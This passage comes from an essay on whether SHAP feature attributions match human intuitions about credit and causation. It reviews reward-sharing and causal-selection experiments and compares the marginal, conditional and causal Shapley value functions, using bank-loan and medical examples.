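| Position | Alice adds | Bob adds | Charlie adds |
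|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Second | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Last | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | **25** | **25** | **10** |

Alice earns twice as much alone as Bob does, but Bob is the better partner for Charlie. The Shapley value averages over all the orders in which the players could join, and it gives Alice and Bob equal shares. D'Eon and Larson built this game and five similar ones to test whether the solo earnings would mislead people, and they did. Most answers lay between an equal split of 20 pieces each and all 60 for Alice, so they gave Bob no more than Charlie.

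The first experiment had a similar result. In one of its games, Alice could earn 40 pieces alone, Bob and Charlie could earn 10 each, and any pair could earn the full 60. The Shapley value gives Alice 30 and the other two 15 each. Fourteen of the 75 participants gave roughly 40, 10 and 10, the amounts each player could earn alone.

In every game of the first experiment, the most common answer was an equal split, which at least 25 people chose. D'Eon and Larson acknowledge that some of these online workers may have wanted to finish quickly. But they note that Kalisch and colleagues also found frequent equal splits in the 1950s, when groups of four to seven people bargained face to face over their own winnings.

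The mixture of equal split and Shapley value that fits de Clippel and Rozen's averages does not describe most of D'Eon and Larson's participants. D'Eon and Larson tried a wider family of formulas that includes all such mixtures. Even allowing a total error of 10 pieces per game, these formulas described only 40% of participants, most of whom had split equally in every game.

They then checked the answers against the axioms behind the Shapley value. When two players were interchangeable, 86.7% of divisions gave them the same amount, as symmetry requires. The 25 people who always split equally satisfy symmetry automatically, but the figure is still 80% without them. The null-player axiom requires giving nothing to a player who adds nothing, but only 11% of divisions did so. People tended to give null players a small round number of pieces, such as 5 or 10, or the 20 pieces of an equal split.

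Shapley's original theorem also uses additivity, which requires a player's reward in two games added together to equal the sum of their rewards in each. D'Eon and Larson tested this with variants of the game above in which each character earned 5 or 10 fewer pieces alone and nothing else changed. The change affects everyone equally and leaves the same 60 pieces to share, so additivity requires the same division in every variant. People kept the same division in 258 of 444 comparisons (58.1%). In 182 of those 258, they split the pieces equally. In the remaining 262 comparisons, they kept the same division only 29% of the time.

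De Clippel and Rozen found that average payments largely satisfied additivity. The two results are compatible because people's departures from an axiom can cancel out in an average, and because de Clippel and Rozen's games had no solo earnings that could distract people.

### Why paying null players breaks the consistency axiom

Young's strong monotonicity axiom is the counterpart of consistency for players: a player's reward should not fall if the player's marginal contribution to every group stays the same or rises. D'Eon and Larson did not test this axiom directly, but they point out that people who violate the null-player and additivity axioms can't be following it.

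Suppose Alice and Bob earn 60 pieces of gold together and Charlie is a null player, meaning he adds nothing. Compare this with a game in which nobody can earn anything. Charlie adds nothing to any combination in either game, so strong monotonicity, applied in both directions, requires that he get the same reward in both. In the second game there is no gold to share and all three players are alike, so by symmetry each gets nothing. Charlie must therefore get nothing in the first game too. Anyone who gives him 10 pieces there violates strong monotonicity, unless they would also give him 10 pieces in the game with no gold.

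Oddly, this violation means Charlie's reward can change even when his contribution doesn't. If he always gets a sixth of the total, he receives 10 pieces when Alice and Bob earn 60 but only 5 when they earn 30.

Dividing credit this way among features would be a serious fault. If the bank's model ignored the applicant's postcode, an explanation that followed the participants' habits would still blame the postcode for a few of the points she fell short by, and she might reasonably conclude that the bank discriminates by neighbourhood. So the experiments count against the claim that people divide credit as SHAP does, but in this respect they give no reason to change SHAP, because a faithful explanation must give no credit to a feature the model ignores.

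People do respect some weaker conditions. Under local monotonicity, a player who adds at least as much as another to every combination must not get a smaller reward. D'Eon and Larson found that 89.0% of divisions in the first experiment and 95.6% in the second met this condition. Under coalitional monotonicity, if one combination becomes more valuable and nothing else changes, none of its members may get less. When Bob's solo earnings rose from 10 to 40, 97.3% of participants gave him at least as much as before. When the earnings of Alice and Charlie as a pair rose from 15 to 45, 77.3% gave both of them at least as much. This second condition was tested on only two pairs of games. An equal split satisfies both conditions automatically, so the percentages somewhat overstate how closely people follow them.

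People's rankings thus mostly match the Shapley value's when one player is at least as useful as another in every combination. The rankings differ when one player is more useful alone and another is more useful with others, as with Alice and Bob. The second situation is likely to be common in a model with many interactions.

### Fairness to people and credit to variables

A defender of SHAP could object that these experiments measure kindness or custom. One of d'Eon and Larson's participants explained that players of such video games usually share their loot equally, regardless of what each player did. People don't feel sorry for a variable such as body temperature, so they might readily give a useless one no credit.

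Some evidence supports this. The musicians' story raised the weight on the Shapley value from 37% to 61%, so the setting matters, and a setting without people might raise it further. D'Eon and Larson suspect that a merger between companies, or a division of losses, would also produce more calculated answers. But it made almost no difference whether de Clippel and Rozen's recipients had earned their baskets in a quiz or got them by luck. Rewarding effort is part of fairness between people but doesn't apply to variables. It apparently had little influence on the results, though participants could not see how hard the quiz was.

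Kindness might explain an equal split, or a few pieces for Charlie, but it doesn't explain why people favoured Alice over Bob. There, people seem to have taken a shortcut and gone by solo earnings, which they could read off the table, because working out what each player adds to every combination takes more effort. People might well take the same shortcut when they divide credit among symptoms. This is a guess, but an experimenter could easily test it by replacing the three characters with three symptoms and the 60 pieces of gold with 60 points of risk.

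The objection also weakens the case made by SHAP's defenders, because one of Lundberg and Lee's own two problems was about sharing money among men. If such problems don't count, the defenders are left with the sickness score and the 2018 tree, where halving gives the right answer.

Researchers also often justify the Shapley value for features in terms of fairness. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) presents the axioms as requirements for a fair explanation, including that it treat every feature equally. Sundararajan and Najmi compare attribution to dividing a shared cost among the people who have to pay it. If fairness to people is irrelevant to variables, symmetry needs a different defence, because an unequal split between a fever and a cough wrongs neither. The obvious defence is that if a model uses two features in the same way, there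 are no grounds for scoring them differently. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on intuitions about fairness.

Tests with real model features can measure how useful the scores are rather than how people would divide the credit. *RankSHAP* (2024) applied Shapley values to models that rank passages of text, and its 30 participants used the scores to put passages in order and to guess the search query. They did better with these scores than with scores from other methods, which suggests that the scores were useful, but they were not asked to divide the credit themselves. Even participants who saw random scores ordered the passages better than the scores warranted, perhaps because they had their own ideas about the topics.

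### Can an explanation make the division seem fair?

People might reject the Shapley value at first but accept it once they see the reasoning. Nizri, Azaria and Hazon tested this in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations* with their X-SHAP procedure, which breaks a game into simpler ones whose fair division is easier to see. In each simpler game, some players contribute nothing and the rest are interchangeable, so the rest share the total equally.

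In one of their examples, one player owns a right glove and two others own a left glove each. A pair sells for $12 and a single glove is worthless. The Shapley value gives the owner of the right glove $8 and the others $2 each, which may seem harsh, since the right glove is also worthless alone.

X-SHAP starts with a game in which only the right glove and the first left glove make a pair, and their owners get $6 each. A second game does the same for the right glove and the second left glove. Together the two games pay out $24, but the three players can sell only one pair, so a third game charges them $4 each to remove the extra $12. The owner of the right glove gets $6 + $6 − $4 = $8, and each of the others gets $6 − $4 = $2.

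Nizri and colleagues first checked how fair people find different divisions in the simple games. In a pilot, 120 people each saw one game and one proposed division, and rated the division's fairness from 1 to 7. Divisions that gave null players nothing averaged 5.76 and 5.83 in the two games, while those that gave null players everything averaged 2.5 and 2.13.

These ratings are surprisingly high compared with the earlier results. One of the two games has the same structure as the game in which only 35% of de Clippel and Rozen's quiz participants gave the third recipient nothing. The wording may partly explain the difference, since Nizri and colleagues called the players "entities" a, b and c, which gave participants less reason to sympathize with them. Rating a division is also a more lenient test than making one. People can agree that a division is fair and still prefer another, so high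 ratings don't show that they would have come up with the Shapley value themselves.

In the main experiment, 630 people rated Shapley divisions of six more complicated games. Some saw the full X-SHAP explanation, while others saw only the simple games without commentary, a different kind of explanation, or none. People who saw the full explanation gave an average rating of 5.32, close to the ratings for the simple games in the pilot. Their ratings were significantly higher than those of every other group except the one that saw the simple games without commentary, so the breakdown into simple games probably accounts for most of the explanation's effect. Ratings were lower in the three games whose breakdown included negative amounts, like the $4 charge for the gloves. Nizri and colleagues prove that some games can't be broken down in this way without negative amounts.

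The experiment shows that people can come to accept the Shapley value when someone takes them through the reasoning. Lundberg and Lee make a different claim, that SHAP matches the credit people already assign. Taking people through the reasoning would also be hard for a predictive model, because X-SHAP may need a separate simple game for every combination of players. Three players have only seven combinations, but a model with dozens of features has far too many to show anyone.

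## How do people judge which of several causes mattered most?

The reward-sharing experiments made participants divide a fixed total among everyone on a list. But in everyday life, people usually explain an event by naming one or two causes and leaving out the rest. If a hiker drops a lit match and a forest burns, people say the match caused the fire. Hardly anyone would mention oxygen, though the fire needed it just as much. Psychologists call this causal selection. People know what all the causes were and still treat some as more important than others.

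Each feature helps produce the model's output, so a list of attributions also ranks causes. Another way to test the claim that SHAP matches human intuition is to check whether it ranks causes as people do when they explain events.

### Unusual causes

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, argue that people's judgements depend on how normal each cause seems. A cause can be abnormal because it seldom happens or because it breaks a rule. In a forest fire started by a match, for example, the lit match is rare, whereas oxygen is always present. In one earlier experiment they describe, an administrative assistant and a professor each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her none to write down an important message later. Both groups usually take pens, but only the assistants are allowed to. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the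 problem, but were less inclined to say so when the story allowed professors to take pens too.

Icard and colleagues suspected that the effect depends on how the causes combine. In one of their stories, Billy and Suzy enter a room and set off a motion detector. Some participants read that the detector reacted only to two people, and others that one person was enough. Billy either was supposed to be there or had been told to stay away. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. A second experiment used causes that were rare instead of forbidden, such as approval by a committee that almost never approves anything. The table shows the average ratings from the 426 people in the first experiment and the 370 in the second whose answers were included in the analysis.

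| | Normal cause | Abnormal cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both causes needed, one breaks a rule | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Either cause enough, one breaks a rule | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Both causes needed, one is rare | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Either cause enough, one is rare | 4.67 | 3.89 |

Being abnormal raised people's ratings of a cause when the outcome needed both causes, and lowered them when either cause was enough. A wish to blame wrongdoers doesn't easily explain this reversal, because the same character breaks the same rule in both versions. Blame may still play some part, because when both causes were needed, breaking a rule raised the ratings less in the one story with a good outcome.

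Icard and colleagues explain the reversal with a formula for the strength of a cause C:

strength = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

One theory is that people judge a cause, C, by imagining other ways things could have gone, and that normal possibilities come to mind more often. When they imagine C absent, they ask whether the outcome would still have happened. When they imagine C present, they ask whether it would have produced the outcome even in slightly different circumstances.

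Suppose the outcome needs both C and another cause, A. Without C it would not have happened, so C's necessity is 1. C is sufficient only when A is also present, so its sufficiency is P(A). The strength of C is then 1 − P(C) × (1 − P(A)), which falls as C becomes more common. If either cause is enough on its own, C's sufficiency is 1 and its necessity is 0, because A would have produced the outcome anyway. The strength of C is then P(C), which rises as C becomes more common.

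The formula also fits an earlier finding about two causes that are both needed. Participants gave a coin flip less credit for winning a game when the player also needed a very unlikely roll of the dice. Icard and colleagues tested only whether people's ratings follow the pattern, not whether people really imagine alternatives in this way.

### How judgements change with probability

In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) measured these effects in finer steps. In their story, Joe reaches into two boxes without looking, draws a green ball from the left and a blue ball from the right, and wins a dollar. He needed both balls to win in the first experiment, but either was enough in the second. Pictures showed the share of green balls in the left box and of blue balls in the right. Each share varied from 10% to 100% in steps of 10,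 giving 100 combinations with about 50 ratings each. The 999 participants in the first experiment and 1,013 in the second rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that drawing the green ball caused Joe to win.

When Joe needed both balls, people rated the green ball lower if green balls were common and higher if blue balls were common. When either ball was enough, they rated the green ball higher if green balls were common. They also rated it slightly lower if blue balls were common, an effect that came mostly from the cases in which every ball in the right box was blue. Icard and colleagues' formula doesn't predict this effect.

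Most ratings changed gradually, but they jumped when a ball's color was certain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the green ball's average rating in the first experiment was only 0.27 when every ball in the left box was green, although the trend in the other ratings pointed to between 0.41 and 0.44. When every ball in the right box was blue, the average was 0.70 instead of the expected 0.53 to 0.55. In that case, the rarity of green balls no longer affected the rating, unless green was certain too. Icard and colleagues' formula correlated at 0.73 with the average ratings in the first experiment and 0.64 in the second, but it did not predict all of these jumps.

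A model Tadeg Quillien proposed in 2020 accounts for much of this. *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) describes the model as follows. People imagine many ways the situation could have turned out and judge a cause by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across them. If the right box holds only blue balls and Joe needs both colours, he wins exactly when he draws green from the left box. The correlation is then perfect, however rare green balls are. If the left box holds only green balls, he draws green whether he wins or loses, so the model gives the green ball no credit. People still give it some, so the model exaggerates the drop in credit.

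When Joe needs both balls, Quillien's model fits the ratings better than Icard and colleagues' formula does. When either ball is enough, it fits them less well than the formula does, but the two do about equally well if the scores of the two balls are scaled against each other.

Kirfel and Lagnado (2018), in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, found that people judge a rarer action to be more of a cause only under some conditions. In their story, Tom and Ben park in a town's two central spaces on a Friday, and a delivery truck can't park. Tom has parked there all week, while in some versions Ben parks there only on Friday. When it took both cars to block the truck, people rated Ben as more of a cause than Tom (6.07 versus 4.86 on a scale from 0 to 10), but only if a sign had told the two men about the truck. In a second experiment with 735 people, the truck came on unpredictable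 days, and how often each man parked there made no detectable difference.

The first limit probably matters little for predictive models, because the effects appeared even though Joe drew his balls blind and knew nothing about the result, and features are more like balls than drivers. The second limit matters when explaining why a borrower defaulted, because a default is never certain in advance. It matters less when explaining the borrower's score, because a finished model normally gives the same score to the same facts.

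### SHAP on the same problems

Suppose two independent causes, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, both occur. To calculate SHAP values, let the value function be the probability of the outcome when we know about only some of the causes.

If the outcome needs both causes, its probability is 0.09 before we know whether either occurred. It rises to 0.9 if we learn only that the rare cause occurred, to 0.1 if we learn only that the common one did, and to 1 if we learn that both did. The rare cause adds 0.81 if we learn of it first and 0.9 if we learn of it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.855. The common cause adds 0.01 if first and 0.1 if second, so its Shapley value is 0.055.

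If either cause is enough, the probability starts at 0.91 and reaches 1 as soon as we learn that one of them occurred. The cause we learn about first adds 0.09 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.045 when we average over the two orders. The table compares these values with the two psychological models, taking the correlation across fresh draws of both causes.

| | Both needed: rare | Both needed: common | Either enough: rare | Either enough: common |
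|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.855 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Icard and colleagues' formula | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Quillien's correlation | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

When the outcome needs both causes, SHAP ranks them in the same order as people do. This is better evidence for SHAP than the symptom problems its developers used, because splitting the credit equally would not produce this ranking. However, about 70% of the average ratings in Joe's first game were between 4 and 6 on the 9-point scale, so people separate rare and common causes much less sharply than SHAP does.

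When either cause is enough, SHAP gives both the same credit, ½ × (1 − p) × (1 − q), where p and q are their probabilities. A cause therefore loses credit as it becomes more common, while people give it more. For example, with blue balls at 50%, the green ball's Shapley value falls from 0.225 to 0.025 as the share of green balls rises from 10% to 90%.

Morris and colleagues in effect tested SHAP on this problem without mentioning it. One of the older measures they examined scores a cause by how much learning about it raises the probability of the outcome. In the game where either ball is enough, that measure is exactly twice the Shapley value, so the two have the same correlation with people's ratings. Icard and colleagues' formula matched the ratings significantly better than any of the other measures.

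SHAP also can't reproduce the effect of breaking a rule on people's judgments, because its values depend on how often things happen and how the model uses them. Professors take pens just as often in both versions of the receptionist's story, so their Shapley value would be the same whether or not they were allowed to take them.

### Judging combinations of causes

People also explain events by combinations of causes, for example by saying that a dry season and strong wind together made a fire spread. Konuk and colleagues asked whether people judge such a combination by adding up or averaging their judgements of the individual causes. In their first experiment, a player, John, draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are coloured. Coloured balls make up 5% of the first urn, 50% of the second and 95% of the third. John draws three coloured balls, and 356 participants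 rated to what extent he won because of each ball, each pair and all three.

Among single balls, people rated the one from the 50% urn highest, and their ratings of the other two did not differ significantly. Among pairs, they rated the one from the 50% and 95% urns significantly higher than both others. About 95% of all wins in this game include that pair. This pattern suggests that people did not build their judgement of a pair from its members, because the 50% ball should then have made an equally good pair with either of the others.

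The Shapley values for John's win are 0.245 for the ball from the 5% urn, 0.234 for the 50% urn and 0.020 for the 95% urn. The pair that people rated highest, the 50% and 95% urns, has the lowest total at 0.25, compared with 0.27 for the 5% and 95% urns and 0.48 for the 5% and 50% urns. Someone who saw only the individual values would conclude that the ball from the 95% urn hardly mattered.

A second experiment with 311 participants used two urns with purple balls and two with yellow ones. John needed two purple or two yellow balls to win, and he drew all four. People rated the rarer purple ball and the rarer yellow ball highest individually, but they rated that pair much lower than either pair of matching colour. On the 9-point scale, matching pairs averaged 7.02 and mixed pairs 4.90. Konuk and colleagues acknowledge that some people may just have preferred balls that looked alike, but the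 matching pairs are also the ones named in the game's rules.

These results count against any explanation that gives one score per feature and leaves readers to work out how features contribute together. SHAP scores are meant to be added up, but the sum for a pair of features may not match people's judgement of that pair. An explanation that matched people's judgements would have to score combinations directly, and a model with 30 features has 435 pairs, before counting larger combinations.

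### Why this rather than that?

The question "Why did the forest burn?" can mean several things. If someone wants to know why it burned today and not yesterday, the answer is the match, because there was oxygen on both days. But if a match burns in one laboratory chamber and goes out in another that has no air, the difference is the oxygen. A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why this rather than that?" by naming what differs between the two cases. People often leave the "rather than that" unsaid. Listeners may then compare the event with what normally happens, which would help explain why unusual causes stand out.

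In the bank's scorecard, how much each variable contributed to the refused applicant's score of 64 depends on whom she is compared with. Suppose her neighbour earns the same but has paid late only once, and her cousin has also paid late twice but earns €50,000. Both score 76 and get a loan. The applicant's 12-point shortfall is due entirely to her second late payment when she is compared with her neighbour, and entirely to her income when she is compared with her cousin. Compared with the average customer, she lost 18 points through late payments and 7 through income.

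All three answers are true. SHAP gives the last one because it measures contributions relative to the average prediction. The applicant probably wants to know why the bank refused her rather than accepted her, and a comparison with the average customer doesn't directly explain that.

In research by Tania Lombrozo and others, cited by Konuk and colleagues, adults who were asked which explanation was more likely to be true preferred the one with fewer unexplained causes, other things being equal. They would prefer one illness that explains both a fever and a cough to two separate illnesses, for example. The preference is less clear when people already know all the causes. In the game with three urns, people generally rated combinations higher than single balls, perhaps because combinations described more of what had happened. In the game with two colours, they rated a combination lower if it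 included a ball that hadn't helped John win. So people seem to object to irrelevant causes, but they don't always want the shortest explanation.

### Should a method copy these habits?

One reason to copy these habits is that people bring them to any explanation they read. Someone who hears that oxygen caused a fire will reasonably suspect that something was odd about the oxygen. Similarly, a list that puts a routine fact at the top may mislead readers even if every number on it is correct. The habits may also be useful in themselves. Konuk and colleagues note that judging a cause across many possible situations produces explanations that apply beyond the case at hand. The refused applicant needs such an explanation if she wants to know what would help next time.

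But these habits can also misrepresent how an outcome came about. In some rounds of the game with two colours, John drew four white balls and lost. One white ball from a purple urn and one from a yellow urn would have been enough for him to lose, yet people's ratings fit a rule under which he loses only if all four balls are white. On average, they rated sets of three white balls at 7.37 and pairs at 6.25, although some of those pairs already guaranteed a loss. They had passed questions about the rules, so they probably hadn't misunderstood the game. Konuk and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may treat "not both" as "neither". A refused loan is also a negative outcome, and an explanation that copied this habit could lead an applicant to believe she had to fix four things when two would be enough.

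An attribution method that copied human judgments would also mislead people when either of two causes is enough for the outcome. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has recently defaulted and anyone who can't prove their income, and an applicant has both problems. An explanation that favoured the more common problem might mention only the missing proof of income. She would supply it and be refused again. SHAP would give both problems the same score, but she couldn't tell from the scores that either one is enough for a refusal. If a method gave the default extra weight because people disapprove of defaulting, its scores would no longer describe the model.

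It is probably best to follow people's habits when choosing what to explain, but to correct their errors when calculating the answer. A bank can compare the applicant with someone it accepted and list the facts that made the difference first, without changing any of the numbers. Shortening the list needs care, because it could remove an entry as important as the one about asthma in the pneumonia model.

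## What does it mean to leave a variable out?

To calculate a Shapley value, we need the model's output for every combination of features, including combinations that lack most of them. This was easy in Joe's games with the coloured balls, because the rules and the boxes determine his chance of winning even when we know only one colour. But the bank's decision trees can't run without both an income and a number of late payments. To find the output "without income", we have to substitute some other income, and different substitutes can lead to different scores.

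The value function is the rule for choosing the substitutes. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Feige and Rowat, 2019) points out that an analyst has to define a value function before calculating Shapley values for a prediction. The uniqueness theorem applies only after that choice, so two analysts who accept the same axioms can get different Shapley values for the same prediction of the same model.

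### Three kinds of substitute

Suppose we know that the refused applicant earns €38,000 and want to leave out her late payments. A marginal value function fills in late payments regardless of income. For each of its customers, the bank combines that customer's number of late payments with an income of €38,000 and runs the model. It then averages the outputs.

A conditional value function fills in the missing variables with values that are likely given the known ones. The bank now averages only over customers who earn about €38,000. If these customers pay late more often than others, more of the filled-in values are late payments.

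A causal value function chooses substitutes for the unknown features based on the effects of setting the known ones. The bank would have to work out how often customers would pay late if their incomes were set to €38,000. If low income leads to late payments, late payments become more frequent. But if illness causes both the low income and the late payments, setting the income doesn't affect late payments, and the substitutes are the same as under the marginal rule.

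In symbols, with S for the known features and R for the rest:

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

causal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

E is the average over the substitutes X_R, and "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable instead of observing it. The literature often calls marginal values "interventional" and conditional values "observational". The term "interventional" is confusing because the intervention changes the numbers fed to the model, not anything in the world.

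*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes that marginal and conditional values are the same when the features are independent. They can differ when features are correlated, so that knowing one tells us something about another.

### A variable and its copy

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a simple example. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, but its output is just x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For instance, x₁ could be a mark in the bank's files for customers who have defaulted, and x₂ the same mark at a credit bureau. For a customer with both marks, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two inputs.

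| What we know | Marginal output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the third row. The marginal rule fills in x₁ from all customers, half of whom have the mark. The conditional rule fills it in from customers whose x₂ is 1, all of whom have the mark. Under the marginal rule, x₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is 0.5 and that of x₂ is 0. Under the conditional rule, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

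In the conditional column, half the credit goes to x₂, a feature the model doesn't use. This is consistent with the rule that a null player gets nothing, because the axioms apply to the value function and not to the model. Adding x₂ first raises the value from 0.5 to 1, so x₂ isn't a null player. Readers who have read that SHAP gives no credit to irrelevant features need to know which value function that claim is about.

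The causal answer depends on who copies whom. If the bureau copies the bank, or both copy a court register, setting the bureau's mark does not change the bank's mark, and the values are 0.5 and 0. If the bank copies the bureau, setting the bureau's mark also sets the bank's, and each gets 0.25. The data are identical in all three cases, so an analyst could not determine which answer is right from any amount of data of this kind.

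People could reasonably call any of these answers intuitive, depending on what they want to know. Someone who wants to know what the model used will say 0.5 and 0, since changing x₂ in the input would do nothing. Someone who wants to know which facts about a customer go with a high output may well say that the two marks are equally informative. A customer who wants her mark removed needs to know where it originates. A claim that SHAP matches intuition is therefore incomplete until we know whether people were thinking about the model or about the world. We can't learn this from Lundberg and Lee's survey problems, because nobody had to fill in a missing symptom or player.

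### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that marginal values are the right ones, even though the marginal rule ignores how the features affect each other. They distinguish a fact about a customer from the number someone types into the model. The typed numbers cause the output, and an analyst can change one of them while leaving the others as they are, however the underlying facts are connected. The average output after such a change is the marginal value function, so an analyst can calculate it without knowing whether low income leads to late payments.

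Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP scores with conditional averages and used marginal averages as an approximation because they are much easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues argued that the scores should be defined with marginal averages instead. They warned other researchers against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately, as Aas, Jullum and Løland had proposed that same year.

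Sundararajan and Najmi argued that the variety of Shapley values in use makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. They also found that conditional values can fail to distinguish between features when measurements are precise. If no two patients share a value on any feature, knowing one feature is enough to identify the patient, which leaves no other patients to average over. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. Treating similar values as equal avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal.

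Sundararajan and Najmi's alternative, Baseline Shapley, replaces missing features with those of a single reference case. They prove that it is the only method to satisfy a longer list of axioms, which this time apply to the model itself. One axiom requires that unused features get zero credit, and another that a temperature get the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. But the theorem holds for a given reference case, and someone still has to pick one. Sundararajan and Najmi see some benefit in having this choice. A bank explaining a refusal could choose a reference person of the applicant's age, so that all the credit goes to things she can change.

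Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither value function is right in general. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features, including age and waist circumference, in a health survey of 25,535 people. Conditional values gave credit to body mass index, which the model didn't use, because it was correlated with features the model did use. They suggest that this could be useful. If a lender removes a sensitive characteristic from its model but the other features still reveal it, its marginal values will be zero but its conditional values may not be.

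They then compared the two kinds of value on two tasks. In the first, which used loans from the website LendingClub, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set the features to their averages one after another, and tracked the predicted odds of default. The odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was close to guaranteed, since in a model of this type a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in log odds from setting that feature to its average. The result is good evidence that marginal values describe the model, but it doesn't show that a borrower could change one fact about herself and keep the others fixed.

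The second task was to find genes that affect a cancer drug's success. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values because they gave some credit to the dropped genes. However, marginal values did about as well when the model spread its weight over correlated genes, and fitting that model took seconds, while part of the conditional calculation took six hours. So even a scientist who only wants to learn about the world may do better to change the model than the value function.

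Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejects this compromise. He shows that with two features, the conditional values are the average of the values from two causal stories, one in which the first feature causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. In the copied-variable example, the first story gives the whole 0.5 to x₁ and the second gives it all to x₂, so each gets 0.25 on average. He concludes that the conditional approach infers causes from correlations and that nobody should use it with correlated features. His objection holds against anyone who reads the scores as causes, but not against an analyst who only wants to know how much each fact reveals about the prediction, because that analyst makes no causal claim.

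### Following the causes

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object instead that marginal values record only direct effects. Their example is a model of bicycle rentals that takes season and temperature as inputs but uses only temperature. Marginal values give the same explanation for two 13°C days, one in autumn and one in winter, even though 13°C is cold for autumn and warm for winter.

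Invented numbers show what a causal value function would do. Suppose the model adds 10 rentals per degree, and the average temperature is 12°C over the year and 4°C in winter. On the winter day, at 13°C, the prediction is 10 above average, so the values for winter and temperature must add up to 10. Marginal values credit all 10 to the temperature. If we always put causes before effects, as Frye and colleagues proposed, winter gets −80 and the unusual warmth gets +90. If we average over both orders, winter gets −40 and the temperature gets +50.

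Heskes and colleagues say that people explain an event by comparing it with what is normal, which fits the experiments on unusual causes in the previous section. They are less sure which causal version people would prefer, because some theories suggest that people imagine many scenarios and others that people credit the root cause. Causal values also need a diagram of what affects what. A bank rarely has one that covers all its features, and the scores will be wrong if an arrow in the diagram is.

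### Patients who can't exist

Another problem with marginal substitution is that it can produce unrealistic inputs. Suppose a hospital's model uses sex and pregnancy, and the patient is a man. To leave out pregnancy, the marginal rule keeps his sex and takes the pregnancy entry from other patients, so some of the resulting inputs describe a pregnant man. The training data included no such patient, so the model's output for him may be close to arbitrary, but it still enters the average. Rozenfeld gives the example of drivers under 16 with a licence, and Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, give that of people who graduated before they were born.

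Suppose a second model in the copied-variable example outputs 11x₁ − 10x₂. Since x₂ always equals x₁, this model gives the same output as the first one for every customer who could exist. But its marginal values for the customer with both marks are 5.5 and −5, instead of 0.5 and 0. Those numbers are faithful to the formula, and a developer could see from them that the model will go badly wrong if the bank's records and the bureau's ever disagree. But they are a bizarre explanation of a decision about a real customer. Conditional values are 0.25 and 0.25 for both models, so they don't reveal the difference. Because marginal scores depend on outputs for cases that never occur, they can make an audit of a model unreliable.

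Rozenfeld regards impossible inputs as a practical problem that analysts can often at least partly fix. Mase and colleagues avoid them altogether with cohort Shapley, which uses only cases in the data. For each feature, an analyst decides which people count as similar to the person in question. The output "knowing only income" is the average prediction for everyone with a similar income, and adding features narrows the group. The method uses a kind of conditional value function and would give each mark in the copied-variable example 0.25.

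Mase and colleagues compared cohort Shapley with the single-reference method on house prices in 506 areas of Boston. For one area, the single-reference method ranked crime as the most important feature, while cohort Shapley ranked it among the least important. Mase and colleagues think crime ranked so high because the single-reference method relied on a combination of values unlike any real area. The model predicted a price of 14.17 for that combination, against 28.38 for the actual area. But cohort Shapley gave high importance to a zoning variable that the model hardly used. Mase and colleagues accept that the two methods address different problems and that cohort Shapley's scores depend on the definition of "similar".

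### Kumar and colleagues' objections

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, conclude that the Shapley value doesn't work as a general measure of importance, whichever value function an analyst picks. They call the choice between the marginal and conditional rules a catch-22. The marginal rule tests the model on unrealistic inputs. In their example, a model is trained on two measurements and their product, and replacing only the product creates cases where it no longer matches the measurements. The conditional rule requires a separate account of how the features are related for every combination of them.

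Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a patient has both a fever and a cough and 0 otherwise, and each symptom is present half the time, independently of the other. For a patient with both, each symptom gets 0.375. Now add a second record of the cough that always agrees with the first. By Kumar and colleagues' formulas, the fever's score rises to 0.417 and each cough record gets 0.167. The two cough scores add up to only 0.333, less than the cough's original 0.375. The predictions haven't changed, yet the fever now looks two and a half times as important as either cough record. If a sensitive characteristic had such a duplicate, two auditors of what is effectively the same model could report different amounts of influence for it.

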